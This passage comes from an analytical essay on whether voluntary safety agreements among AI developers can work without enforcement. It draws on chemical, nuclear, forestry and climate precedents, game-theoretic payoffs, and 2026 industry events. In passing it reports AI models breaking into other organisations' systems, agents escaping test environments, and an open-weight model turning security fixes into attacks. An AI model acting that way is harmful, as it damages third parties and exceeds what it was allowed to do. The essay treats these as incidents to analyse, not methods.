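The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. The results probably differ because members had a much stronger private reason to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions.

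Like Responsible Care, the White House accord of September 2026 followed embarrassing incidents and has no penalties. If the comparison holds, the accord will do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of model weights, than to prevent harm to other people. Six developers can watch one another more easily than hundreds of chemical companies could. But researchers could check Responsible Care only because US law required plants to report their emissions, and AI developers publish no comparable measure of harm.

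### INPO, peer pressure with a regulator behind it

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 threatened the future of every American nuclear operator. By the end of that year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them belong to it. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's results at a private meeting, so a bad grade is embarrassing, and it also raises the company's insurance premiums.

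The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% to 88% of its potential.

INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. Every operator joined, so there is no group of non-members for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Operators also had a commercial motive, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money.

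*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how much INPO's influence depended on the regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then took his criticisms to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. INPO had no power to order a shutdown itself, and its peer pressure worked only after the regulator had done so.

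A disaster at one AI developer would probably hurt all the others, as it would among nuclear operators. US law formalizes this shared interest for nuclear operators by requiring each to help pay for a serious accident at any other's plant, but AI developers have no such shared liability.

AI developers compete for the same customers, so they also have more to lose by sharing than nuclear operators did. In the 1980s, most electric utilities sold power in separate territories, so an operator that taught another how to avoid a fault did not lose customers. And no American agency licenses frontier models, so nobody can shut down a developer's operations as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom. INPO is good evidence that an inclusive body can combine frank sharing with high standards, but weak evidence that it could do so without a regulator.

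### Rival standards for forests

In forestry, several voluntary agreements compete for the same companies. Environmental groups and some businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. It sets standards for managing forests and lets owners who meet them label their wood. Many timber companies and forest owners thought the standards too demanding and created their own schemes. These included the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the United States and what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which began in Europe and later endorsed the American scheme.

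The American forestry industry's scheme at first let companies judge their own compliance, but later added outside audits and a more independent board. Overdevest (2010), in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, argues that competition pushed standards up because campaigners repeatedly published comparisons of the schemes. Large buyers also added pressure. In 1999 Home Depot promised to favor certified wood, so a scheme that buyers didn't trust was worth less to its members.

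The industry-backed schemes still covered more forest. In 2019 PEFC had certified roughly 320 million hectares and FSC roughly 200 million, and about 90 million of those hectares had both certificates. These doubly certified forests are the closest parallel to overlapping coalitions. But an owner can often earn both certificates with the same management practices, much as an AI developer can satisfy several agreements with one safety framework. The second certificate then adds another audit and access to more buyers, but not necessarily more protection for the forest.

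Evidence on whether certification protects forests is mixed. *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no sign that FSC certification reduced deforestation in Mexico. *FSC-Certified Forest Management Benefits Large Mammals Compared to Non-FSC* (Zwerts and colleagues, 2024) used camera traps in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. It recorded mammals about one and a half times as often in certified areas as in uncertified ones, and the difference was greatest for large species. Both studies compare certified forests with uncertified ones, so they don't show whether rivalry between schemes makes certification work better.

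Competition improved the rules of forest certification because people outside the industry could compare schemes and take their business elsewhere. The FSC also gives environmental and social groups votes alongside companies, whereas only companies belong to the main AI agreements. Banks, hospitals and governments that buy AI services could influence AI safety schemes as retailers influenced wood certification, if the planned Standards Authority and any rival published requirements that customers could compare. If customers did not care about the difference, a developer could join the least demanding scheme.

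## What changes when developers are unequal?

The players in the 2020 coalition model are all the same size. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether several coalitions would still do better than an inclusive one if the largest player free-rode in all of them. This matters because AI developers are far from equal. But a large developer may have more reason to contribute than anyone else.

### A leader that contributes alone

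Suppose, as in the first section, that a unit of safety work costs 1 and is worth 3 in total to six developers. This time each developer's benefit is proportional to its market share, since a company with more customers has more business to protect. The leader has 40% of the market and the other five have 12% each. The leader gets back 1.2 from a unit of its own work, so it contributes even if nobody else does. Each of the others would get back only 0.36, so it contributes nothing.

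| Net result | Leader | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 0 |
| Only the leader contributes | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| All six contribute | 6.2 | 1.16 |

Mancur Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small. The leader makes the whole contribution and ends with less than any free-rider. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the argument to international organisations. They concluded that members spend too little in total and that larger members pay more than their proportional share, and supported both conclusions with data from NATO and the United Nations.

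Inequality helps here, since nobody would contribute if the six shares were equal. But with only one of six possible units provided, the group's total gain is 2 instead of 12. If some units are worth more than others, a developer with a market share *s* provides only those worth more than 1/*s* in total. The leader's threshold is 2.5, but the group would gain from any unit worth more than 1, so units worth between 1 and 2.5 are not provided.

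The example also requires a single dominant developer. The AI industry is probably closer to having three leaders with 25% each, who would each get back 0.75, so none of them would contribute. People don't always follow Olson's logic, though. In the experiment in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, poorer participants contributed more than richer ones.

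### What if the leader free-rides everywhere?

A leader that knows the payoffs in this example has no reason to free-ride, but a leader that imitates does, because it sees five rivals doing better. If its share were above 44%, it would do better than them despite what it gives up, and imitators would start copying it. With a share of 50%, the leader would end with 0.5 and each of the others with 0.3. A small developer that copied it would give up 1 to get back 0.3.

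When developers differ in size, imitators can mistake the effects of size for the effects of conduct. This partly answers the question that Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open. In the arrangement that worked best for imitators, six developers form all fifteen pairs, and each unit contributed to a pair is worth 1.5 to each member. If five developers contribute to all their pairs and the leader contributes to none, the contributors average 1.7 per pair. A leader the same size as the others averages 1.5, so contributing looks like the better choice.

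If each unit is worth 2 to the leader because it has more customers, the leader averages 2 without contributing, and the others have reason to copy it. An advantage of just over 13% is enough to produce this reversal. If one of the five stops contributing, contributors and free-riders both average 1.4, so payoffs alone may not carry the decline much further. But if the leader never changes its conduct, the others can keep copying it.

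The pairs still do no worse than an inclusive coalition, because imitators would stop contributing there too. Developers that know the payoffs would keep contributing in either structure.

A prominent developer's good example can spread in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated AI races among up to about a thousand players, each competing only with those it is linked to. Suppose the race is short, and skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with precautions, but players who imitate others and all have the same number of links mostly skip them.

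Precautions became more common when a few players, called hubs, had many more links than the rest. The hubs tended to be careful and others copied them. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some players permanently careful, starting with the best connected. In long races, doing this to the largest hub alone was usually enough to make the whole population careful.

These players differ in how many rivals they have, not in size. A hub's payoff is also the sum over all its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's total by its number of links, the improvement almost vanished. The six largest developers all compete with one another, so none of them would be a hub. The result is more relevant to the wider industry, where a few companies supply or compete with hundreds of smaller ones.

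### How unequal are AI developers?

The gap in capability is surprisingly small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models that anyone can download with the best models that companies keep on their own servers. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

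The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates could be too low. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests may measure the gap more accurately.

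Computing power is also unequal. Chinese developers generally have less of it than American ones, partly because of US controls on exports of advanced chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. A developer can therefore have a model close to the frontier and still be far behind in how many people it can serve. Releasing the model's weights lets other organisations run it on their own machines.

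Third, developers differ in how much they would lose in an accident. Suppose a serious accident at any developer costs the industry 100, divided by market share as before, and a precaution that costs 3 removes a 10% chance of such an accident. The precaution is worth 10 to the industry, 4 to the leader and 1.2 to each of the others, so the leader takes it with its own models and the others don't, although an accident at any of them would do just as much damage.

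Olson's more hopeful point, that a large member may provide a public good by itself, has a serious limit here. The leading developer can find a jailbreak and warn everybody, but it can't take precautions inside another company. The developers with the least to lose may therefore be the most dangerous, however much the leader contributes.

### Paying reluctant developers to join

The leader could make side payments to the others in return for contributing. A developer with 12% of the market loses 0.64 on each unit it produces, and the leader gains 1.2 from that unit. If the leader covers the loss of all five, it spends 3.2 and ends with 3.0, compared with 0.2 when it contributes alone. Each of the others ends with 1.8. Inequality makes these payments worthwhile. If all six had equal shares, each would gain 0.5 from a rival's unit, the same amount the rival would lose by producing it.

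In *Side-payments*, Sælen used real figures for 141 countries and blocs to simulate climate clubs that grow in this way. Each member spends 1% of its GDP on cutting emissions. One or more "enthusiasts" start the club, which then pays each reluctant newcomer just enough to cover its loss, as long as existing members gain more than that from the newcomer's cuts. The table shows the share of world emissions the final club covers if cuts by every country would bring benefits worth twice their cost.

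| Founders | Only founders pay | All members pay | All pay, but never a richer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| China, US and EU | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa | 56% | 62% | 53% |

A zero means that the founders did worse with the club than without it and gave up. The choice of founders matters a lot when the benefits are modest. If the benefits are three times the cost, the US could start alone and reach 67% even if nobody else paid. In the club that China, the US and the EU start and pay for, Japan is the largest country to stay out, and it would want $48 billion a year to join. Rich countries with low emissions and little to fear from climate change cost the most to recruit and add the least. A large technology company with a minor AI business might be similar.

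Sælen points out that side payments replace one free-rider problem with another. Suppose two leaders have 30% each and four other developers have 10% each. A unit is worth only 0.9 to a leader, so neither leader contributes. Either would pay a small developer the 0.7 it needs to contribute, but would prefer the other leader to pay. Recipients can also take the payment and not do the work, although donors can then withhold the next payment.

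### What could developers offer one another?

Rivals seem unlikely to pay each other cash, but developers have other things to offer. Computing power would be valuable to a company like Moonshot, but risky to give. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide computing power between safety and performance. In their model, the better a developer performs relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win the race, and a disaster harms them all.

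Cheaper computing power for one developer can make a disaster more likely, because the recipient may use it to catch up and its rivals then neglect safety to stay ahead. A large enough subsidy has the opposite effect, because it puts the recipient so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Where safety and performance compete for resources, Jensen and colleagues find that it is often better to subsidise the more productive developer than the less productive one. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals can also backfire.

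That is awkward for a coalition, which would want to use side payments to bring in laggards. Donors could restrict the donated computing power to safety tests, but the recipient could then move its own computers from testing to training. US export controls would also limit what an American company could offer a Chinese one.

A leader can also offer a laggard technical knowledge instead of money. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard gives up one dangerous line of work. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly like this, since countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Sharing knowledge can succeed where a promise of money fails, because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. With money, the laggard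 knows in advance that the leader will have no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead.

When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. It isn't obvious whether a gap of three or four months is in that range. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up if the laggard is not very capable or the rivalry is moderate. Moonshot is capable, and the rivalry between the US and China is not moderate, so these more comforting cases may not apply.

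*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if every company published its capability discoveries immediately. No company could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real open releases come late and leave some research private. The leading company would also have to give up its lead, which would be hard for a company whose value depends on that lead.

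Early warnings are the safest inducement to offer, because they take little effort to send and help little in building a more capable model. Early access to a new model, so that others can test it or prepare their defences, carries a moderate risk, because a rival could also use the access to copy the model. A coalition could reasonably start with warnings and offer more to members that have contributed. However, warnings are least useful to a developer that doesn't much mind if its models misbehave.

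### Who is missing from the core?

The companies with the most to lose are the most likely to form a stable core, but their precautions also depend least on an agreement. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed the White House accord of September 2026, so it does not include the developers of the two best open-weight models in Raschka's comparison.

Their absence matters partly because nobody can recall an open-weight model. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it for every user, but people who have downloaded a model can keep the old version. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A core of closed developers could keep its own models from doing this,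 but an attacker would use a different model.

The core could still help outsiders by publishing its methods. But it would miss what outsiders learn from their own incidents, and it could not make them use the published methods.

An agreement on pacing would suffer more. If the core members stopped improving their models completely while Moonshot carried on at its present speed, Moonshot would catch up in about three months on Raschka's figures, or six if the core members only slowed to half speed. It might take longer, since companies have unreleased models and Moonshot may learn less when there are fewer new models to study.

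Gan's calculations suggest that partial restraint can achieve little. In a scenario with three equal companies, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit disappears. These figures depend on assumed risks, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its exact size.

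### Coalitions split by country

If American and Chinese developers can't join the same agreement, those in each country could form their own. *Climate policies under wealth inequality* (Vasconcelos, Santos and colleagues, 2014) studies a related problem in a model of rich and poor countries that imitate one another. In the model, inequality increased cooperation, and the rich often made up for what the poor did not contribute. But when countries copied only others of similar wealth, contributions from the poor could collapse.

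*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) extends the model so that the danger recedes as countries' efforts succeed. The model has 40 rich countries and 160 poor ones, and a rich country's contribution is four times a poor one's. Countries meet in random groups of six, and each group must reach a target. One rich and one poor contributor are enough, but about a quarter of the groups have no rich member and need five of their six members to contribute.

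When countries copy successful countries, whether rich or poor, 83% of the rich and 78% of the poor contribute. A moderate preference for copying similar countries does not reduce contributions. If countries copy only those in their own wealth group, most of the rich still contribute, but only 25% of the poor do.

Developers that learn only from companies in their own country could end up in a similar position. As an earlier section showed, two separate trios hide the whole return on a contribution if each developer can judge only its own partners.

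A single link between the countries would help only modestly. Suppose A, B and C are American, D, E and F are Chinese, and C and D also form a pair. Each unit is again worth 1.5 to every member of the coalition that receives it. If A is the only contributor, it ends with 0.5, B gets 1.5 and C averages 0.75 over its two coalitions. A is then 0.625 behind its partners' average, compared with 1 without the link. The private return, here 1.5, would have to exceed 4 for A to end up ahead of that average.

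The Seoul commitments already include developers from both countries, but they give Chinese and American developers little chance to see what the other side gains from sharing safety work. Testing each other's models or exchanging warnings would reveal more. Pacheco and Santos also find that a few poor countries that contribute unconditionally can offset the effects of countries copying only their own kind. The equivalent would be a few Chinese developers sharing safety work at home whether or not their rivals did, which would give other Chinese companies an example to copy without a cross-border agreement.

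## Do developers pursue only profit, and do they know what safety work returns?

Most of the models so far assume that a developer cares only about its own payoff, and that it either knows exactly what safety work returns or knows nothing and copies whoever is ahead. Real AI companies fit neither assumption well. If companies have other motives, the models may be too pessimistic. What companies know matters even more, because the main argument for overlapping coalitions is that these coalitions give developers information.

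### How much concern for others would be enough?

In the original six-developer game, a unit of safety work costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each developer. Suppose a developer values its rivals' gains at a fraction *w* of its own. It then contributes if

$$0.5 + 2.5\,w > 1$$

so it needs to care about its rivals only 20% as much as about itself. If each unit is also worth 10 to the public, and the developer gives the public the same weight, 4% is enough. A company doesn't have to be saintly to contribute without enforcement.

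But companies that imitate successful competitors have little reason to copy a contributor with unselfish motives. They see it earn 1 less than every free-rider, and they can't tell from its accounts how much its founders value a lower risk of disaster.

### Missions, owners and staff

Some developers have written unselfish aims into their founding documents. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This would involve both sharing and pacing. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

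Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This rule protects a board that pays for unprofitable safety work, but it puts little pressure on a board that doesn't. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

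Control may matter more than legal form. Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company but can choose most of its directors. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The newsletter Sources adds that a new board committee will audit whether releases meet those criteria. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so the committee's independence depends on his goodwill. Mowshowitz's *AI #132 Part 2* describes OpenAI's board as a rubber stamp and Meta as purely Zuckerberg's.

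Investors in a company listed on the stock market expect growth, which discourages executives from slowing down. But they can also sue if the company misleads them about something important, which could include a specific claim about safety. American courts usually dismiss such suits when the claim was vague, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises.

Researchers have unusual influence because companies compete for them and they can leave. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman called it "very important", according to a reporter's notes quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. The notes also suggest that OpenAI influenced its wording. So the petition was probably not simply staff opposing management. It let people at every level ask the government for something no company wanted to do alone.

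### The prospect of regulation

Companies may also share safety work in the hope of avoiding a stricter law, but avoiding a law is itself a public good among developers, which weakens this motive. Suppose a new law would cost each of the six developers 4, and a unit of safety work makes the law 5 percentage points less likely. That unit saves every developer an expected 0.2, including the free-riders. The contributor's private marginal return rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which is still below 1.

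Companies can also fight the law directly. Meta has created four political action committees to oppose state regulation of AI and plans to spend $65 million in 2026, according to the newsletter Platformer.

The motive is stronger if a regulator treats contributors better than free-riders, as the EU does by giving signatories of its code an easier way to show compliance. It is also stronger if refusing looks dangerous. In the summer of 2026 the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft of an officially voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which Mowshowitz considered mandatory in effect. A company that joins under such pressure is not really cooperating without enforcement.

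Voluntary promises can invite regulation as well as prevent it. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, quoting their companies' past promises to stop development if they could not control the risks. He told them to keep their word and pause, or he and his Senate colleagues would act (the letter is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Sanders used the promises as a standard to hold the companies to, even though no court could have enforced them.

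### Can bad publicity replace a regulator?

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines reputation as a motive. In its model, companies make AI products and users decide whether to adopt them. A company earns *b* from each user who adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it *c*. Users gain from a safe product and lose from an unsafe one, but can't tell whether a product is safe.

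Some users always adopt and others never do. Some follow a careless news outlet whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss. The rest pay for a careful outlet that judges companies correctly with probability *q*. Only these last users treat safe and unsafe companies differently, so if they make up a share *x* of all users, safety pays when

$$(2q-1)\,b\,x > c$$

In one of the paper's settings, *b* is 0.4 and the careful outlet is right 90% of the time. If safety costs 0.1, it becomes profitable once 31% of users follow that outlet. If it costs 0.2, 63% must follow it, and above 0.32 safety is never profitable. At a cost of 0.1, safety is also unprofitable if the outlet is right less than 62.5% of the time, even if every user follows it.

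Widespread safety is also unstable because it removes users' reason to check. If using a careful outlet lowers a user's payoff by 0.05 and safety lowers a company's by 0.2, users do better to adopt everything without checking when more than about 88% of companies are safe. Companies then start to cut corners, careful reporting becomes valuable again, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle doesn't always start. In the same setting, with users evenly divided among the four strategies, these cycles occur when 50% of companies start out safe, but starting with 45% leads to a collapse in which no company makes safe products and nobody adopts them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points in another setting, and 38.6% ended in this collapse. In simulations where players occasionally changed strategy at random, the population could recover.

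The press has changed how AI companies behave. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention a Vox investigation into contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story appeared. But the researchers' model includes only harm to a product's own users, who can stop using it. If an AI agent breaks into another company, the victims may not be customers of the agent's developer. And reporters can't easily praise or shame a company for warnings it sends, or doesn't send, through a confidential exchange.

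### Zuckerberg's case against an agreement

Three days after Amodei first proposed pacing, Zuckerberg (2026) replied in a post on X that no coordinated slowdown was necessary because every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. He reasoned that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. As an example, he cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he stressed Meta hadn't asked everyone else to go first.

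In terms of the six-developer game, Zuckerberg claims that the private marginal return on safety work is already above 1 and that developers know it. If he is right, they will do the work whichever coalitions they form, and even if they form none.

He has a point about some kinds of safety work. A developer whose agent deletes users' files will lose customers, and will fix the fault without any agreement. The Muse delay, taken at face value, shows a company accepting a commercial cost on its own.

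The argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the user. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, told Fortune (2026) that he doubts Meta or anyone else could control such systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had the incentives Zuckerberg describes when their models broke into other organisations' systems.

Liability has a limit too, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the earlier example, a precaution costs 3 and removes a 10% chance of an accident costing 100. Even if a company with assets of 20 were liable for all the damage, the precaution would save it at most 2, so the company wouldn't take it. This limit matters much more for a catastrophe than for a leaked conversation.

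The best reply about competition is in Yank-Jacobs (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, which argues that companies that try to commit to safety may fall behind if a major rival can gain ground by putting speed and scale before safeguards. This depends on how well customers can judge safety and how much they care about it. People inside the industry seem to think the pressure is real. Even Meta's director of alignment and risk signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes it as a problem. Altman also conceded that competition might keep AI companies from putting safety first, according to 澎湃新闻's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026).

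Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that in October Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown, as Meta released models that put it among the leaders. His refusal is a bigger obstacle to pacing than to exchanging warnings.

Even if he is right about safety work, his argument doesn't extend to sharing it. Suppose a unit of alignment work costs 1 and brings its developer 1.5, of which 0.6 comes from customers who leave less trustworthy rivals. The developer will do the work, but it loses the 0.6 if it gives the results to those rivals. The more alignment distinguishes products, as Zuckerberg says it increasingly does, the more reason a company has to keep its methods secret.

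### When do mixed motives produce empty signatures?

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the White House accord of September 2026 includes the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is very close to Zuckerberg's position. Yank-Jacobs, who calls the text "toothless", says Zuckerberg wrote it, which would help explain the similarity. Amodei also signed it, though he wanted far more. A text that both men would sign probably requires little that either would otherwise have refused to do.

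A company that intends to contribute nothing can still gain by signing. Suppose signing brings goodwill worth 0.3 and costs 0.1 in lawyers' time. All six developers then sign. But they get the same goodwill whether or not they contribute, so a unit of safety work still costs 1 and returns 0.5, and nobody does any.

Reputation changes that only if people can tell who has kept the promise. A company that would lose 1 from being caught keeps its word when the chance of being caught is above 50%. A vague promise lowers this chance because nobody can say what would count as breaking it.

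So motives other than profit strengthen cooperation when the reward depends on doing the safety work, as it does for researchers who care whether their employer really tests its models. They only lead developers to sign agreements if the reward comes with the announcement. Most of the motives above can have either effect. A senator, for example, may be satisfied by a signing ceremony or may ask a year later what came of the agreement.

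### What developers know

People who follow the industry disagree about which game best describes AI developers' situation. Zuckerberg thinks each company's own incentive is enough to keep it careful. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the leading American companies feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that the danger was already great enough for a company to stop capabilities research even if it had to do so alone. Irving and Zuckerberg both believe self-interest is enough to make a company careful, but they disagree about what a self-interested company should do.

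Developers could hardly disagree this much if the payoffs were known, so they are not the informed players that the treaty models assume. They also differ from the imitating players in the 2020 model, who know nothing about their actions except the results.

A developer knows what its safety team costs and what else those engineers could have built. It can use its rivals' products, read their published research and learn about public incidents. It knows far less about how much a given piece of safety work lowers the risk of a serious accident. It also can't see most of what its rivals contribute, or how capable their unreleased models are.

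### Why is it hard to learn from accidents that don't happen?

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a safety programme does nothing and that it halves the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%. It adopts the programme, and a year passes without an accident. The chance of that was 95% if the programme works and 90% if it doesn't, so the developer's confidence that it works should rise only from 50% to just over 51%. After ten years without an accident, it should be about 63%. To be 95% sure, the developer would need about 55 such years, and its models would be very different by then.

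Six developers that used the same programme and pooled their records could reach the same confidence in about nine years, which is still far too slow. Near misses are more useful because they are more common. If agents escape from test environments 40 times a year without a precaution and 20 times with it, a developer would probably notice the difference within six months. But it would still have to assume that whatever prevents small escapes also prevents large ones.

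Imitating others is even less reliable. Suppose a precaution costs 1 a year and reduces the annual chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and an accident costs the developer 30. The precaution saves the developer an expected 1.5 a year, so its private marginal return is 1.5 per unit spent. The developer that pays for the precaution gets all of the benefit, so the return isn't obscured by a shared benefit as it is in an inclusive coalition.

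Now compare a careful developer with a careless one at the end of each year.

| What happens in the year | Chance | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has an accident | 85.5% | The careless one, by 1 |
| Only the careless one has an accident | 9.5% | The careful one, by 29 |
| Only the careful one has an accident | 4.5% | The careless one, by 31 |
| Both have an accident | 0.5% | The careless one, by 1 |

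The careful developer is ahead by 0.5 on average, but the careless one is ahead in more than 90% of years. Under the 2020 model's copying rule, at its published setting, imitators would still tend to copy the careful developer, but only about 4% as strongly as if they could see the average difference. The tendency is weaker because an imitator's probability of switching can't exceed 1, however large the loss. If players responded ten times as strongly to differences in payoff, they would copy the careless developer instead.

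Overlapping coalitions can reduce the information penalty in the 2020 model, which comes from benefits that all members share. But they don't make rare accidents more frequent, so bad luck hides the value of precautions in any coalition structure.

### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

Developers are unsure how bad an AI catastrophe would be and how capable a model must be to cause one. Two experiments on climate change suggest that the second kind of uncertainty does much more damage to cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that when people know where a dangerous threshold lies, fear of crossing it makes collective action almost certain. Cooperation collapsed when people were unsure where the threshold was, but uncertainty about how much they would lose made no real difference.

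Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how the amount of uncertainty affects cooperation. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. Before buying, students made nonbinding pledges about how much they would contribute.

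The required number of chips was either exactly 150 or a random number from a range centred on 150. Groups learned the number only after they had contributed. The right-hand column follows from the payoffs and applies once the group's total is within the range.

| Chips required | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Private return on a €1 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
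| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% | €15.05 for the last chip needed |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% | €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% | €0.55 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% | €0.20 |

The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the last three rows, only one group had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7%.

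The private return explains the sudden change. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the person who buys it. If the range is 20 chips, the extra chip is worth only €0.75. The return falls below the price of the chip when the range is wider than 15.8 chips, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the dividing line. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, because an even chance of losing €10 or €20 is the same as losing €15 to someone who cares about the average result.

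People who start out uncertain can recover to some extent if they learn more. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a game in groups of six over ten rounds. Judged against a threshold of $120, 90% of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, compared with 30% when it could be anything from $0 to $240. A warning halfway through raised success to only 40% when it narrowed the range to $84 to $156, and to 70% when it narrowed the range to $108 to $132. The narrower warning clearly increased contributions, but with ten groups of each kind, its improvement in success over no warning could have been due to chance.

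The results are most relevant to pacing, where developers need to stop before they reach some dangerous level of capability. Developers can exchange warnings about jailbreaks without agreeing on what that level is. But if they want to slow down in time, a dispute over whether a catastrophe could happen next year or in ten years may matter more than one over whether it would kill thousands or millions.

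Companies write thresholds into their safety frameworks, but they can't be sure these match the point where danger starts. In August 2026 OpenAI placed its Astra model in its "critical" category and locked it down, according to Mowshowitz, yet Altman still intended to release it soon. Better tests could narrow the range in which that point might lie, and sharing them could help developers agree on the range. The tests would have to narrow it a great deal, and nobody seems close to locating the point to within 10%.

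Developers also don't know the odds, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg told their participants that every number in the range was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier experiments, some of which find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others find no difference. Developers might therefore cooperate even less than the students did.

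### Would overlapping coalitions tell developers what they need to know?

A developer can learn something from belonging to overlapping coalitions if the coalitions do similar work, if it can see who contributed, and if results arrive before its next decision. Some kinds of safety sharing meet these conditions much better than others.

| Safety sharing | Are coalitions comparable? | Are contributions visible? | When do results appear? |
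|---|---|---|---|
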